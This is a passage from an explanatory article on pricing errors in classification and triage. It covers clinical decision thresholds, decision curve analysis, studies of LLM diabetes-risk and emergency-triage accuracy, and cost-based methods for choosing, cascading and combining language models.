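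Weighting helped most clearly on artificial data in which the cost of an error on each item could be predicted almost perfectly from the item's features. Kang and Mussmann suggest that training on costs works to the extent that a model can predict from the input how costly an error would be.

The gains may also be small because weighting changes the best decision only when the more likely label is the one with less at stake. Suppose a model can't tell a group of comments apart, and 60% of them were voted toxic by six to four while 40% were unanimously voted harmless. Ordinary training teaches the model to flag them all, because most are toxic. Training on costs teaches it to leave them up, because flagging them has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2.40, or 0.96, and leaving them up has an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.34, or 0.20. If such groups are rare, a model with enough data and capacity will make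 nearly the same decisions with or without the weights.

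## Medical risk and triage

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure what is wrong. Treating someone who doesn't have the disease is a false positive, and leaving someone who has it untreated is a false negative. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease should be before a doctor treats it.

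In the simplest case, no further test is available. Let B be the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H its harm to a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above

p* = H/(H + B).

This is the same as the bank's formula, with B as the benefit a sick patient misses after a false negative and H as the harm a healthy patient suffers after a false positive. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold for treatment is a 10% probability of disease.

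When a test is available, there are two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the test is worth its risks because the result could change whether the doctor treats. The bank's rule for sending payments to a human checker has the same form.

Unlike most fields, medicine has clinical trials that measure some of the harm errors cause. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% risk of a serious side effect. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth instead,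 the threshold would be 5%.

Patients may not consider the two events equally bad. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues multiply the threshold by how much the patient minds the harm compared with the disease, so it doubles for someone who minds a serious bleed twice as much as a blood clot. They also warn against using the original formula when the disease is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second clot, because the formula then counts that event in both the probability and the benefit. The heart attack calculation avoids this by comparing the harm directly with the reduction in risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have not used the original model much, because its thresholds differ implausibly from those seen in practice.

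### Net benefit

A threshold settles what to do for one patient. To score a model on many patients, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method based on a quantity called net benefit. If π is the prevalence,

net benefit = hit rate × π − false-alarm rate × (1 − π) × p*/(1 − p*).

The first term is the share of all patients who have the disease and get flagged. In the second term, the false-alarm rate times (1 − π) is the share of all patients who get flagged without having the disease. The last factor, the odds at the threshold, equals C_FP/C_FN and converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of finding one sick patient. A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 sick patients in every 100 with no false alarms.

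Net benefit is the prevalence minus the expected cost, with the cost measured in misses:

net benefit = π − expected cost/C_FN.

At any cost ratio, the model with the highest net benefit therefore has the lowest expected cost. Flores and colleagues prove the same relation in different notation.

A doctor can treat nobody or treat everybody without a model. Treating nobody produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is zero. Treating everybody has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, so its net benefit is π − (1 − π) × p*/(1 − p*). This is above zero when the threshold p* is below the prevalence π. As at the bank, a model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of both policies.

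These policies are also common in practice. Urologists routinely biopsy every man with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Vickers and colleagues imagine a second test for such men, 10% of whom have a high-grade cancer. The test detects 40% of these cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other men. The formula gives the following net benefits, in true positives per 100 men.

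| Threshold | Cost ratio (FN:FP) | Biopsy everyone | Use the test | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19:1 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 9:1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4:1 | −12.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

Following the test is the best of the three policies when a missed cancer is between 2.25 and 13.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad should ignore the test and biopsy everyone.

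To find a doctor's threshold, one can ask how many biopsies the doctor would do to find one high-grade cancer. An answer of 10 means a threshold of 10%. Doctors and patients have different thresholds, so a decision curve plots net benefit across a range of them. A reader can then look for the model with the highest curve over the range that seems reasonable. In the prostate example, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before doing a biopsy. Decision-curve analysts have criticised the Brier score for averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use.

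*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes it as a major advantage that the method needs no outside data on costs or preferences. Drawing the curve doesn't require such data, but choosing which part of it to read still requires a judgement about how bad each error is. The method makes that judgement easier, because a doctor who has never thought about cost ratios can usually say how many biopsies are too many to find one cancer.

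### Whether models respond to stated costs

A doctor who uses a language model might tell it how bad each error is. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether this works. They used the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which covers 768 women. It lists eight measurements for each woman, such as age, blood glucose and body mass index, and whether she developed diabetes within five years. They turned each record into a short description and asked a model to classify the woman's risk, answering only HIGH or LOW.

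The four models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). Some prompts left out the costs, and others stated one of 11 cost ratios from 20:1 to 1:20. Liu and colleagues phrased each ratio in three ways. The original compared the costs of a "false negative" and a "false positive", the second compared missing a patient with flagging one needlessly, and the third compared a missed diagnosis with an unnecessary alert. A separate set of prompts added a hint to err towards high or low when uncertain.

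Liu and colleagues first checked whether the models had the information they needed. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for women who developed diabetes and for women who didn't, then classified other women by which average their activations were closer to along the line between the two. This method had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, about the same as ordinary classifiers achieve on this dataset. The same method also identified which error the prompt had made more serious. It did so perfectly in the early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, though partly because the two kinds of prompt contain different words.

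Liu and colleagues then tested whether the costs moved the models' decisions in the right direction. For each woman, they calculated the log-odds of HIGH, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of HIGH to the probability of LOW. This measure can show a shift too small to change the answer.

In the mirror test, the log-odds should rise when a miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and fall when a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a miss. A model that merely reacts to the larger number will move the log-odds the same way both times and fail the test.

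Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. The two large models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, passed with the original phrasing but failed with the other two, and the small models failed with all three. With the original phrasing, Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds rose by 0.71 when misses became more serious and fell by 0.24 when false alarms did, while Qwen-2.5-32B's rose by 0.46 and fell by 0.67. With the third phrasing, Qwen-2.5-32B moved towards LOW as misses became more serious, which is the opposite of what a doctor would want.

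The coherence test measures whether each woman's log-odds follow the right order across all five ratios on each side. It uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of ratios is in the right order and −1 if every pair is in the wrong order. The two combinations that passed the mirror test also did best on this one. Their median tau was between 0.60 and 1.00 on both sides, and tau was positive on both sides for 78% of the women with Llama-3.1-70B and 85% with Qwen-2.5-32B. A third combination was weakly positive on both sides, and the other nine failed.

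The count of 2 depends on which ratios one compares. When Liu and colleagues used 10 instead of 20 in the mirror test, Llama-3.1-70B moved in opposite directions with the other phrasings too. But a doctor needs a model to give the same answer however the costs are worded, and none of the four models did.

Passing the mirror test also requires only a shift in the right direction, however small. A tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the log-odds of the optimal threshold by ln 10, or about 2.3. If a model's log-odds of HIGH measured how far a patient's risk is above the threshold, they should move by the same amount. The shifts in the two successful cases were all less than a third of that. Liu and colleagues did not test for proportionality, and a model's probability of HIGH need not work this way. Still, small shifts will change few decisions.

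They mention other limits. Finding information in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it, and they examined the activations only at the last token of the prompt. They used one small dataset, and when a model is already nearly certain to answer HIGH for a patient, that probability can't rise much further. They didn't test models that reason before answering, which they leave to future work. All four models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models or models trained specifically to apply costs.

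### What the default operating points cost

A model trades off misses against false alarms even when the prompt doesn't mention costs. Liu and colleagues report each model's operating point under such prompts but don't calculate the resulting cost. The accuracies and costs below are calculated from those operating points and the prevalence in the dataset, where 268 of the 768 women (34.9%) had diabetes. Costs are per patient, with a false alarm costing 1.

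| Policy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.53 | 63.1% | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 62.6% | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.62 | 57.9% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.72 | 52.4% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 65.1% | 0.35 | 3.49 |
| Flag everyone | 1 | 1 | 34.9% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

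Llama-3.1-70B is the most accurate of the four models and Qwen-2.5-7B the least. But if a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen-2.5-7B does best, and Llama-3.1-8B, the second most accurate, does worse than flagging everyone. If the two errors are equally bad, all four models do worse than flagging no one.

The best choice is to flag no one at cost ratios below about 1.1, use Llama-3.1-70B from there to 7, use Qwen-2.5-7B from 7 to 26, and flag everyone above 26. Qwen-2.5-32B is never the best choice, even though no other model dominates it. It beats Llama-3.1-70B only at ratios above 8.4 and Qwen-2.5-7B only below 6.2.

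The models' ranking changes mainly because some label cases HIGH more readily than others. By the signal-detection formulas, their sensitivities range from 1.2 to 1.5, while their criteria range from −0.6 to −1.3. If their scores follow the bell curves that the theory assumes, their default thresholds would be ideal at cost ratios of about 4:1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 6:1 for Llama-3.1-70B, 7:1 for Qwen-2.5-32B and 13:1 for Qwen-2.5-7B. A hospital that swapped one of these models for another would therefore change its policy on missed cases without deciding to. Under the same assumption, moving Llama-3.1-70B to the threshold that minimizes its cost at 10:1 would reduce that cost from 0.59 to 0.55, nearly the same as Qwen-2.5-7B's.

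The break-even ratio of 7 is rough because the difference in misses between Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B is only about 13 women. The prompt also asked for a level of risk, not a prediction or an action. A woman with a 30% chance of developing diabetes is at high risk in the ordinary sense, but a HIGH answer counts as a false alarm in the table if she does not develop it.

Prevalence matters as much here as it did for the bank. In a clinic where 10% of patients will develop diabetes, Llama-3.1-70B would again have the lowest cost at 10:1, with 0.55 against 0.67 for Qwen-2.5-7B, provided that both models kept their operating points. Flagging every patient would cost 0.90.

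### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

Triage involves more than two choices, because a patient may need an ambulance, an appointment or nothing. In January 2026, OpenAI launched a consumer version of ChatGPT for health questions, and Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

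The main test used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results and once with only symptoms and history. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health each of the 60 cases in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the prompt included an "anchoring" statement, such as a friend's or relative's view of the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

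Three physicians independently classified each case and then agreed on an answer. Half of the cases had one correct triage level, and the other half had two acceptable ones. An answer below the acceptable range counted as under-triage, and an answer above it counted as over-triage. The results below are for the cases with one correct level.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
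|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| B (within weeks) | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C (24 to 48 hours) | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D (emergency) | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The 64.8% over-triage rate at level A includes any advice to see a doctor. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), the chatbot referred none of these patients to the emergency department. The rate was 95% when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, and 34% when it included test results or other measurements.

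The 51.6% under-triage rate represents 33 of 64 responses to four cases describing two emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged worsening asthma in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In an additional test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues distinguish these "classic" emergencies from "evolving" ones like the first two, where the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. Counting all 192 responses together would lower the under-triage rate to 17%.

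These counts allow a rough comparison of harms if the only decision is whether to send the patient to the emergency department. Among the 480 responses in the table, ChatGPT Health caught 31 of 64 emergencies and sent at most 36 other patients to the emergency department. Following its advice would do less harm overall than sending everyone if a missed emergency is less than about 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, but few people would put the ratio that low for an illness that can kill.

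However, emergencies made up 13% of these responses by design. If they were 1% of real questions and the operating point stayed the same, the break-even ratio would be about 175. If the mix of emergencies also matched all six scenarios, including the classic ones, it would be about 525. The case against the chatbot therefore depends heavily on how many of its users have emergencies and what kinds they have. This test was not designed to measure either.

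Counting answers as too high or too low also doesn't measure how far off they are. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers the triage levels from 1 to 4 and also scores each answer by subtracting the correct level from the chatbot's. Over-triage gives a positive score and under-triage a negative one, so the two cancel out in an average. The absolute difference avoids this, but both versions treat the step from a home remedy to a routine appointment as equal to the step from an appointment within two days to an emergency, although doctors would not consider them equal.

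When asked how confident they were, the chatbots in that study reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency. A clinic could not have caught those errors by having a person review low-confidence answers.

### The effect of the answer format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the design of the ChatGPT Health test doesn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. According to Medical Economics, the company argued more specifically that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test's prompts told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

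Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much such choices matter. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one version of each of the 60 cases. ChatGPT Health itself was unavailable in their region, so they could not test it. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. In the free-text conditions, two language models assigned each answer a letter.

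| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Accuracy varies by less than 6 percentage points while emergency under-triage triples, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss the larger effect. But the emergency figures again come from only four cases, and the right comparison for the 16.7% is ChatGPT Health's result on the same four versions, one miss in four, not 51.6%.

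The ranking of the models also changes with the format. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate with the original prompt, at 85.8%, but came fifth of six, at 76.7%, when the prompt used patients' wording and the model answered in free text. Each figure comes from 120 responses, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

Most of the extra misses in free text may have been fairly mild. Every under-triaged emergency in the patient-worded free-text condition received a C, meaning "within 24–48 hours", but the advice was typically to be seen the same day. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so this advice got the same letter as advice to see a doctor in two days. A cost matrix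 that gave both answers the same penalty would also fail to distinguish them.

The benchmark's correct answers are open to dispute. A physician who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers, chosen to include difficult ones, rated 20 of 23 as clinically safe. In 15 contested cases, the physician chose a level within the benchmark's accepted range only 6 times. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department immediately. If that patient belongs at level C, 28 of the 33 ChatGPT Health answers counted as missed emergencies were correct. One physician's opinion can't overturn the agreed judgement of three, but the headline rate depends on this single clinical question.

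Free text can also make models look better. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it wrote freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0 and 25. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored, because each format produced new answers.

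In about 60% of the free-text answers, the recommended urgency depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A test that stops after one message can't show whether the patient would then have reached the emergency department in time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests in which the model can ask questions and receives scripted answers. Scripted patients may still be easier to help than real ones. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information, partly because they left out details or misunderstood its replies.

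## Choosing a model by the dollar price of an error

In the comparisons so far, all the costs came from models' decisions. But models also cost money to run, and users have to wait for their answers. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put all of this into dollars. The expected cost of a query is

running cost + (price of latency × delay) + (price of error × error rate) + (price of abstention × abstention rate).

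The price of error is the most that the organisation using the model would pay to avoid one mistake. The other two prices are the most it would pay to save a second or minute of waiting and to avoid an "I don't know". A hospital that uses a model to write up medical notes might price an error at over $100 and a minute's delay at $1. For an online shop's search box, an error might cost $1, but a delay of even a tenth of a second drives customers away.

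Buyers more often compare models on a chart of error rate against running cost. This lets them discard any model that is both more expensive and less accurate than another. Among the remaining models, greater accuracy costs more, and the chart can't show whether it is worth the extra money, because that depends on what an error costs the buyer.

If a cheap model costs C₁ per query and has an error rate of e₁, and a more accurate one costs C₂ and has an error rate of e₂, their expected costs are equal when C₁ + λe₁ = C₂ + λe₂, where λ is the price of error. The break-even price is therefore

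λ* = (C₂ − C₁)/(e₁ − e₂).

For example, if one model costs $0.001 per query and gets 30% of queries wrong, and another costs $0.05 and gets 10% wrong, their total costs are equal when each error costs $0.049/0.20, or about $0.25. If an error costs more than that, the model with the higher price per query has the lower total cost. When delay also costs money, the numerator includes the cost of the extra waiting.

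The formula uses one price for all errors, but a buyer can price false positives and false negatives separately. At the bank, model B's errors cost $11.75 less per payment than model A's, so B would still be the better choice if it cost $11 more per payment to run.

### Six models on hard mathematics questions

Zellinger and Thomson tested three reasoning models and three non-reasoning models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The last column shows the average cost per question of each model's errors if every error costs $50.

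| Model | Error rate | Running cost (1 = lowest) | Delay (1 = shortest) | Cost of errors at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.0% | 1 | 1 | $12.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.6% | 2 | 2 | $15.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.0% | 3 | 3 | $11.00 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 2.8% | 4 | 6 | $1.40 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 3.8% | 5 | 4 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 5.8% | 6 | 5 | $2.90 |

Llama 3.1 405B and R1 can be ruled out whatever errors and delays cost, because each is more expensive, slower and less accurate than another model (Llama 3.3 70B and o3, respectively). The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others, but that is still only cents, so at $50 per error the choice is between Qwen3 and o3. Qwen3's errors cost 50 cents less per question than o3's. If a minute's delay costs $1, o3 is the better choice only if it answers at least half a minute sooner.

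The paper gives two figures for the price of error above which reasoning models are worth their extra running cost when delay costs nothing. The abstract and conclusion give $0.01. The results section gives $0.20, and its charts show $0.20 for questions of medium difficulty and $0.14 for the hardest. Zellinger's doctoral thesis, *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (2026), includes the paper as a chapter and repeats both figures without reconciling them.

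The error rates support the higher figures. The charts compare the average reasoning model with the average non-reasoning model. On the hardest questions, their error rates differ by 21.4 percentage points, so a break-even price of $0.14 per error implies that reasoning costs about 3 cents more per question. That fits the paper's statement that queries cost between 1 and 10 cents. A break-even price of $0.01 would imply a difference of only a fifth of a cent. Buyers choose between specific models, though, and the break-even price for two models can differ from the average. If Qwen3 costs 1 cent per question and Llama 3.3 70B a tenth of a cent, they break even at about $0.04 per error.

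All of these prices are low. A mistake that only requires someone to spend five minutes redoing the work costs more than $0.20 if that person earns more than $2.40 an hour.

Putting a price on delay changes the result much more. When delay cost up to $5 a minute, reasoning models generally did better if an error cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, the threshold is given as $100 in the results section but $10 in the introduction. The experiment tested only error prices that were powers of ten, so the true threshold may lie between the two. o3 would break even with Llama 3.3 70B somewhere in that range if it took between 12 seconds and 2 minutes longer to answer.

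Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful human work should usually buy the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than running it. This was good advice when the stronger models made about a sixth as many errors as the weaker ones. It is less convincing when the best models have similar error rates. If a new model costs 5 cents more per query and avoids one error per 500 queries, it is worth buying only if an error costs more than $25.

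Buyers also need to measure running costs on their own queries. Reasoning models differ widely in how much text they generate before answering, and users pay for that text. According to a summary of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, which covers eight reasoning models and nine tasks, the model with the lower list price had the higher total cost in 21.8% of pairwise comparisons, up to 28 times as high.

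### Passing doubtful questions to a larger model

A company can also use two models in a cascade. A small model answers each question and estimates its confidence in the answer. If that confidence is below a threshold, a larger model answers instead. Zellinger and Thomson tested a cascade with Qwen3 as the larger model. They showed the small model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. They chose the threshold using 250 of the hardest questions and tested the result on 250 others.

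Qwen3 alone generally did better than a cascade starting with GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3 70B if an error cost more than $0.10 and delay was free. That threshold rose to $10 when a minute of delay cost $0.50, and to $1,000 when a minute cost $10, because a cascade saves time on the questions that never reach the slow model.

Llama 3.1 405B was a much better first stage, although it was the least accurate of the six models on its own. Its cascade beat Qwen3 alone at most combinations of prices, including some with errors at $10,000 each. Zellinger and Thomson explain this with a formula for a cascade's error rate:

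e = (1 − d) × e_small + d × e_big + Cov(D, big model wrong) − Cov(D, small model wrong).

Here d is the share of questions that the small model passes on, and D is 1 for a question it passes on and 0 for one it answers. The first two terms give the error rate if the small model passed on questions at random. The covariances measure how much more often each model is wrong on the questions passed on than on questions chosen at random. The last term is large when the small model passes on the questions it would have got wrong. The other covariance is usually much smaller.

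Suppose a small model passes 20% of the questions to a larger model, which has a 3% error rate on whichever questions it gets. If the small model has a 30% error rate and passes on only questions it would get wrong, the covariance between passing on a question and getting it wrong is 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.14. The cascade would have a 24.6% error rate if the small model passed on questions at random, so its actual error rate is 24.6% − 14%, or 10.6%. If the small model instead has a 24% error rate but would get only 44% of the questions it passes on wrong, the covariance is 0.04 and the cascade's error rate is 15.8%. The less accurate small model makes the better first stage because more of the questions it passes on are ones it would get wrong.

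The result at $10,000 is much less certain than this explanation. At its overall error rate, Qwen3 would get about 7 of the 250 test questions wrong. At $10,000 per error, one more mistake in 250 raises the average cost by $40 per question, far more than a cascade could save on running costs. The winner at that price could depend on one or two questions. Llama 3.1 405B also marked all the answers in the experiment, which may have made its judgement of its own answers look better. Zellinger and Thomson think this effect was small because Llama saw the correct answer when marking.

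The price of abstention matters when a model can pass questions to a person. Zellinger's thesis reports that Qwen3's error rate on hard MATH questions fell from 3% to less than 1% when an expert, assumed to be always right, took over the 7.5% of questions on which it had reasoned longest. That is 7.5 referrals to avoid at least 2 errors per hundred questions, so referring questions saves money if an error costs more than about 3.75 times as much as a referral, or $37.50 if the expert charges $10 per question. Long reasoning was also a useful warning sign of errors for R1, but not for o3.

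### What a diagnostic error costs

To show how a company could estimate its own price of error, Zellinger and Thomson work one out for medical diagnosis from malpractice data. They multiply the average payout in a lawsuit by the probability that an error leads to one:

1. A doctor faces a malpractice claim about once every 13.5 years and makes about 100,000 diagnoses in that time, so the chance that a diagnosis leads to a claim is 1 in 100,000.
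2. Two thirds of claims involve a genuine error.
3. About 1 in 100 diagnoses is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an error leads to a claim is (2/3 × 1/100,000)/(1/100), or 1 in 1,500.
4. The average payout is about $500,000, and a 1,500th of that is $333.

Yet the same passage opens by putting the price at about $1,000, and a later passage puts it between $100 and $1,000. The calculation doesn't explain the $1,000 figure, which would require only 1 diagnosis in 300 to be wrong. The error rate is also the weakest input, because it combines a finding that 1 in 20 adults experiences a diagnostic error each year with a guess at how many diagnoses an adult receives. If the average payout covers only claims that ended in a payment, the estimate is too high, because the calculation applies that average to every claim.

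The difference doesn't affect the choice between reasoning and non-reasoning models, since $333 and $1,000 are both above every threshold in the experiment. It can affect the choice between a cascade and a single model. Zellinger and Thomson suggest avoiding cascades for diagnosis, but at $10 a minute their own threshold is $1,000, so at $333 the cascade would usually be the better choice.

A larger problem is that the estimate covers only legal liability. By its own numbers, 1,499 of every 1,500 errors lead to no claim, so it values them at zero, however ill the patients become. If patients became less likely to sue, the price of an error would fall even if the errors did just as much harm. This fits a definition of the price as what the organisation would pay, but it makes $333 a poor estimate for anyone who also counts the patient's costs. The $333 is also an average over all diagnoses,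 from colds to cancers.

### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a metric that doesn't require putting a price on errors. If a model solves a problem with probability R and each attempt costs C, it needs 1/R attempts on average to get a correct answer. The expected cost of a correct answer, which they call the cost of pass, is therefore C/R.

Zellinger and Thomson object that a model with 50% accuracy won't necessarily solve a given problem within a few attempts, because it may solve half of the problems every time and the other half never. This is a sound objection to dividing running cost by average accuracy, but Erol and colleagues define the success rate R separately for each problem and estimate it from eight attempts. They use a human expert's fee instead whenever it is lower than the model's cost of pass, which is infinite if all eight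 attempts fail.

The two calculations give very different results. These are for a sample of 128 MATH problems, where the expert charges $12 per problem.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per attempt | Cost ÷ average accuracy | Average cost of pass with the expert available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% | $0.00015 | $0.0004 | $3.38 |
| o3-mini | 88.6% | $0.0054 | $0.006 | $0.76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.9% | $0.01 | $0.011 | $0.21 |
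| o1 | 89.5% | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.90 |

Llama is the cheapest by the simple ratio but the most expensive once the expert has to solve the problems it can't. Nearly all of the last column is the expert's fee, so this metric also relies on a price for failure, which here is $12. The totals imply that Llama failed every attempt on about 36 of the 128 problems and R1 on about 2. Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can never solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 16 attempts on average will fail all eight about 60% of the time.

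The answer to the objection leaves another difficulty. Trying again until an answer is right only works if somebody can tell, at no cost, when it is right. A programmer with a good set of tests may be able to, but a patient with a wrong diagnosis usually can't. If v is the cost of pass, then

v = C + (1 − R)v,

so the metric treats an error as costing v, the expected cost of starting again. That is a fraction of a cent for a cheap model on an easy problem, and it differs from model to model even when the harm from a wrong answer is the same.

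Accounting for the price of an error can change the advice on majority voting. Erol and colleagues found that taking the majority of three or four answers from a model did not reduce the lowest cost of pass on any of six datasets. But if voting adds 2 cents per question and avoids one error per hundred questions, it is worth using whenever an error costs more than $2.

### Deciding which model to ask next

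A cascade queries its models in a fixed order and usually ignores earlier answers once it passes a question on. Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, work out the best order for each case and combine all the answers. Their method is for yes-or-no classification and minimises error rate + λ × running cost, so the price of an error is 1/λ.

After each answer, the system updates the probability that the correct label is "yes". It then uses dynamic programming to compare the expected cost of stopping with that of querying each remaining model, including the value of any later queries.

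Suppose a website loses $1 for every post it misclassifies, and a post is 70% likely to be harmful, judging by its text alone. Several models are each right 90% of the time, make independent errors and cost 5 cents per question. Classifying the post as harmful without asking a model costs an expected 30 cents, so it is worth asking one. If that model also classifies the post as harmful, the probability rises to 95%. The expected cost of an error is now 4.5 cents, less than the price of asking another model, so the system stops. If the model classifies the post as harmless, the probability falls to 21%. Stopping would then cost an expected 21 cents, and asking a second model reduces this to 15 cents, including its fee.

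In practice, the system has to learn these probabilities from labelled examples. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on seven tasks, including content safety, health and judging the work of AI agents. At nearly all budgets, it was more accurate than existing cascades and than routers, which send each question to a single model. On cases that every model got right, its accuracy was within 1.3% of a majority vote's, and it made 38% to 86% fewer calls.

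They also prove that the benefit of adding a model is limited by how much information it adds to the answers already available. Even a very accurate model adds little if it nearly always agrees with the others. On the content-safety task, the cheapest model gave the most information for its cost, so the system ran it on most posts and used the expensive models mainly at the highest budgets.

The published method assigns false positives and false negatives the same cost, so when it stops, it chooses the more likely label. If a missed harmful post costs a website nine times as much as a wrongly removed one, the website should remove any post with a probability of harm above 10%, including the post at 21%. The calculation could account for unequal costs by replacing the error rate at each stopping point with the expected cost of the better decision. This would also change which models are worth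 querying, because an answer is worth paying for only if it could move the probability across the new threshold, alone or combined with later answers.

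## Forecasts scored by the money they would earn

On a prediction market, the price of a contract determines what an error costs, whereas in the cases so far somebody had to estimate it. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who buys at 50 cents loses 50 cents if the event doesn't happen, and one who declines to buy at that price misses a gain of 50 cents if it does.

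Suppose a market offers 100 such contracts at 50 cents each. The true chance of the event is 50% for 90 of them and 60% for the other 10. Forecaster A repeats the market price, giving 50% for every event. Forecaster B gives 60% for every event, and forecaster C gives the true chances. Each buys one of every contract it values above the market price.

| Forecaster | Expected total Brier score (lower is better) | Contracts bought | Expected profit | Expected profit with a 2-cent fee per contract |
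|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| B | 25.8 | 100 | $1 | −$1 |
| C | 24.9 | 10 | $1 | $0.80 |

B is less accurate than A but makes more money before fees. Its mistakes on the 90 contracts lose nothing on average, because a trader who follows it pays 50 cents for contracts worth 50 cents. On the other 10, the trader pays 50 cents for contracts worth 60. A makes nothing because its forecasts only repeat what the price already shows, though they could still help someone who can't see the price.

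The price works like the threshold in the earlier cases, since buying is profitable when the probability is above the price. A and B would both buy every contract at any price below 50 cents, only B would buy between 50 and 60 cents, and neither would buy above 60 cents. The contracts are worth 51 cents on average, so B gains at prices between 50 and 51 cents and loses at prices between 51 and 60. The Brier score averages over cost ratios, so it covers that whole range, and A does better over it. B does better at this market's price of 50 cents, but the fee raises the price to 52 cents, where A does better.

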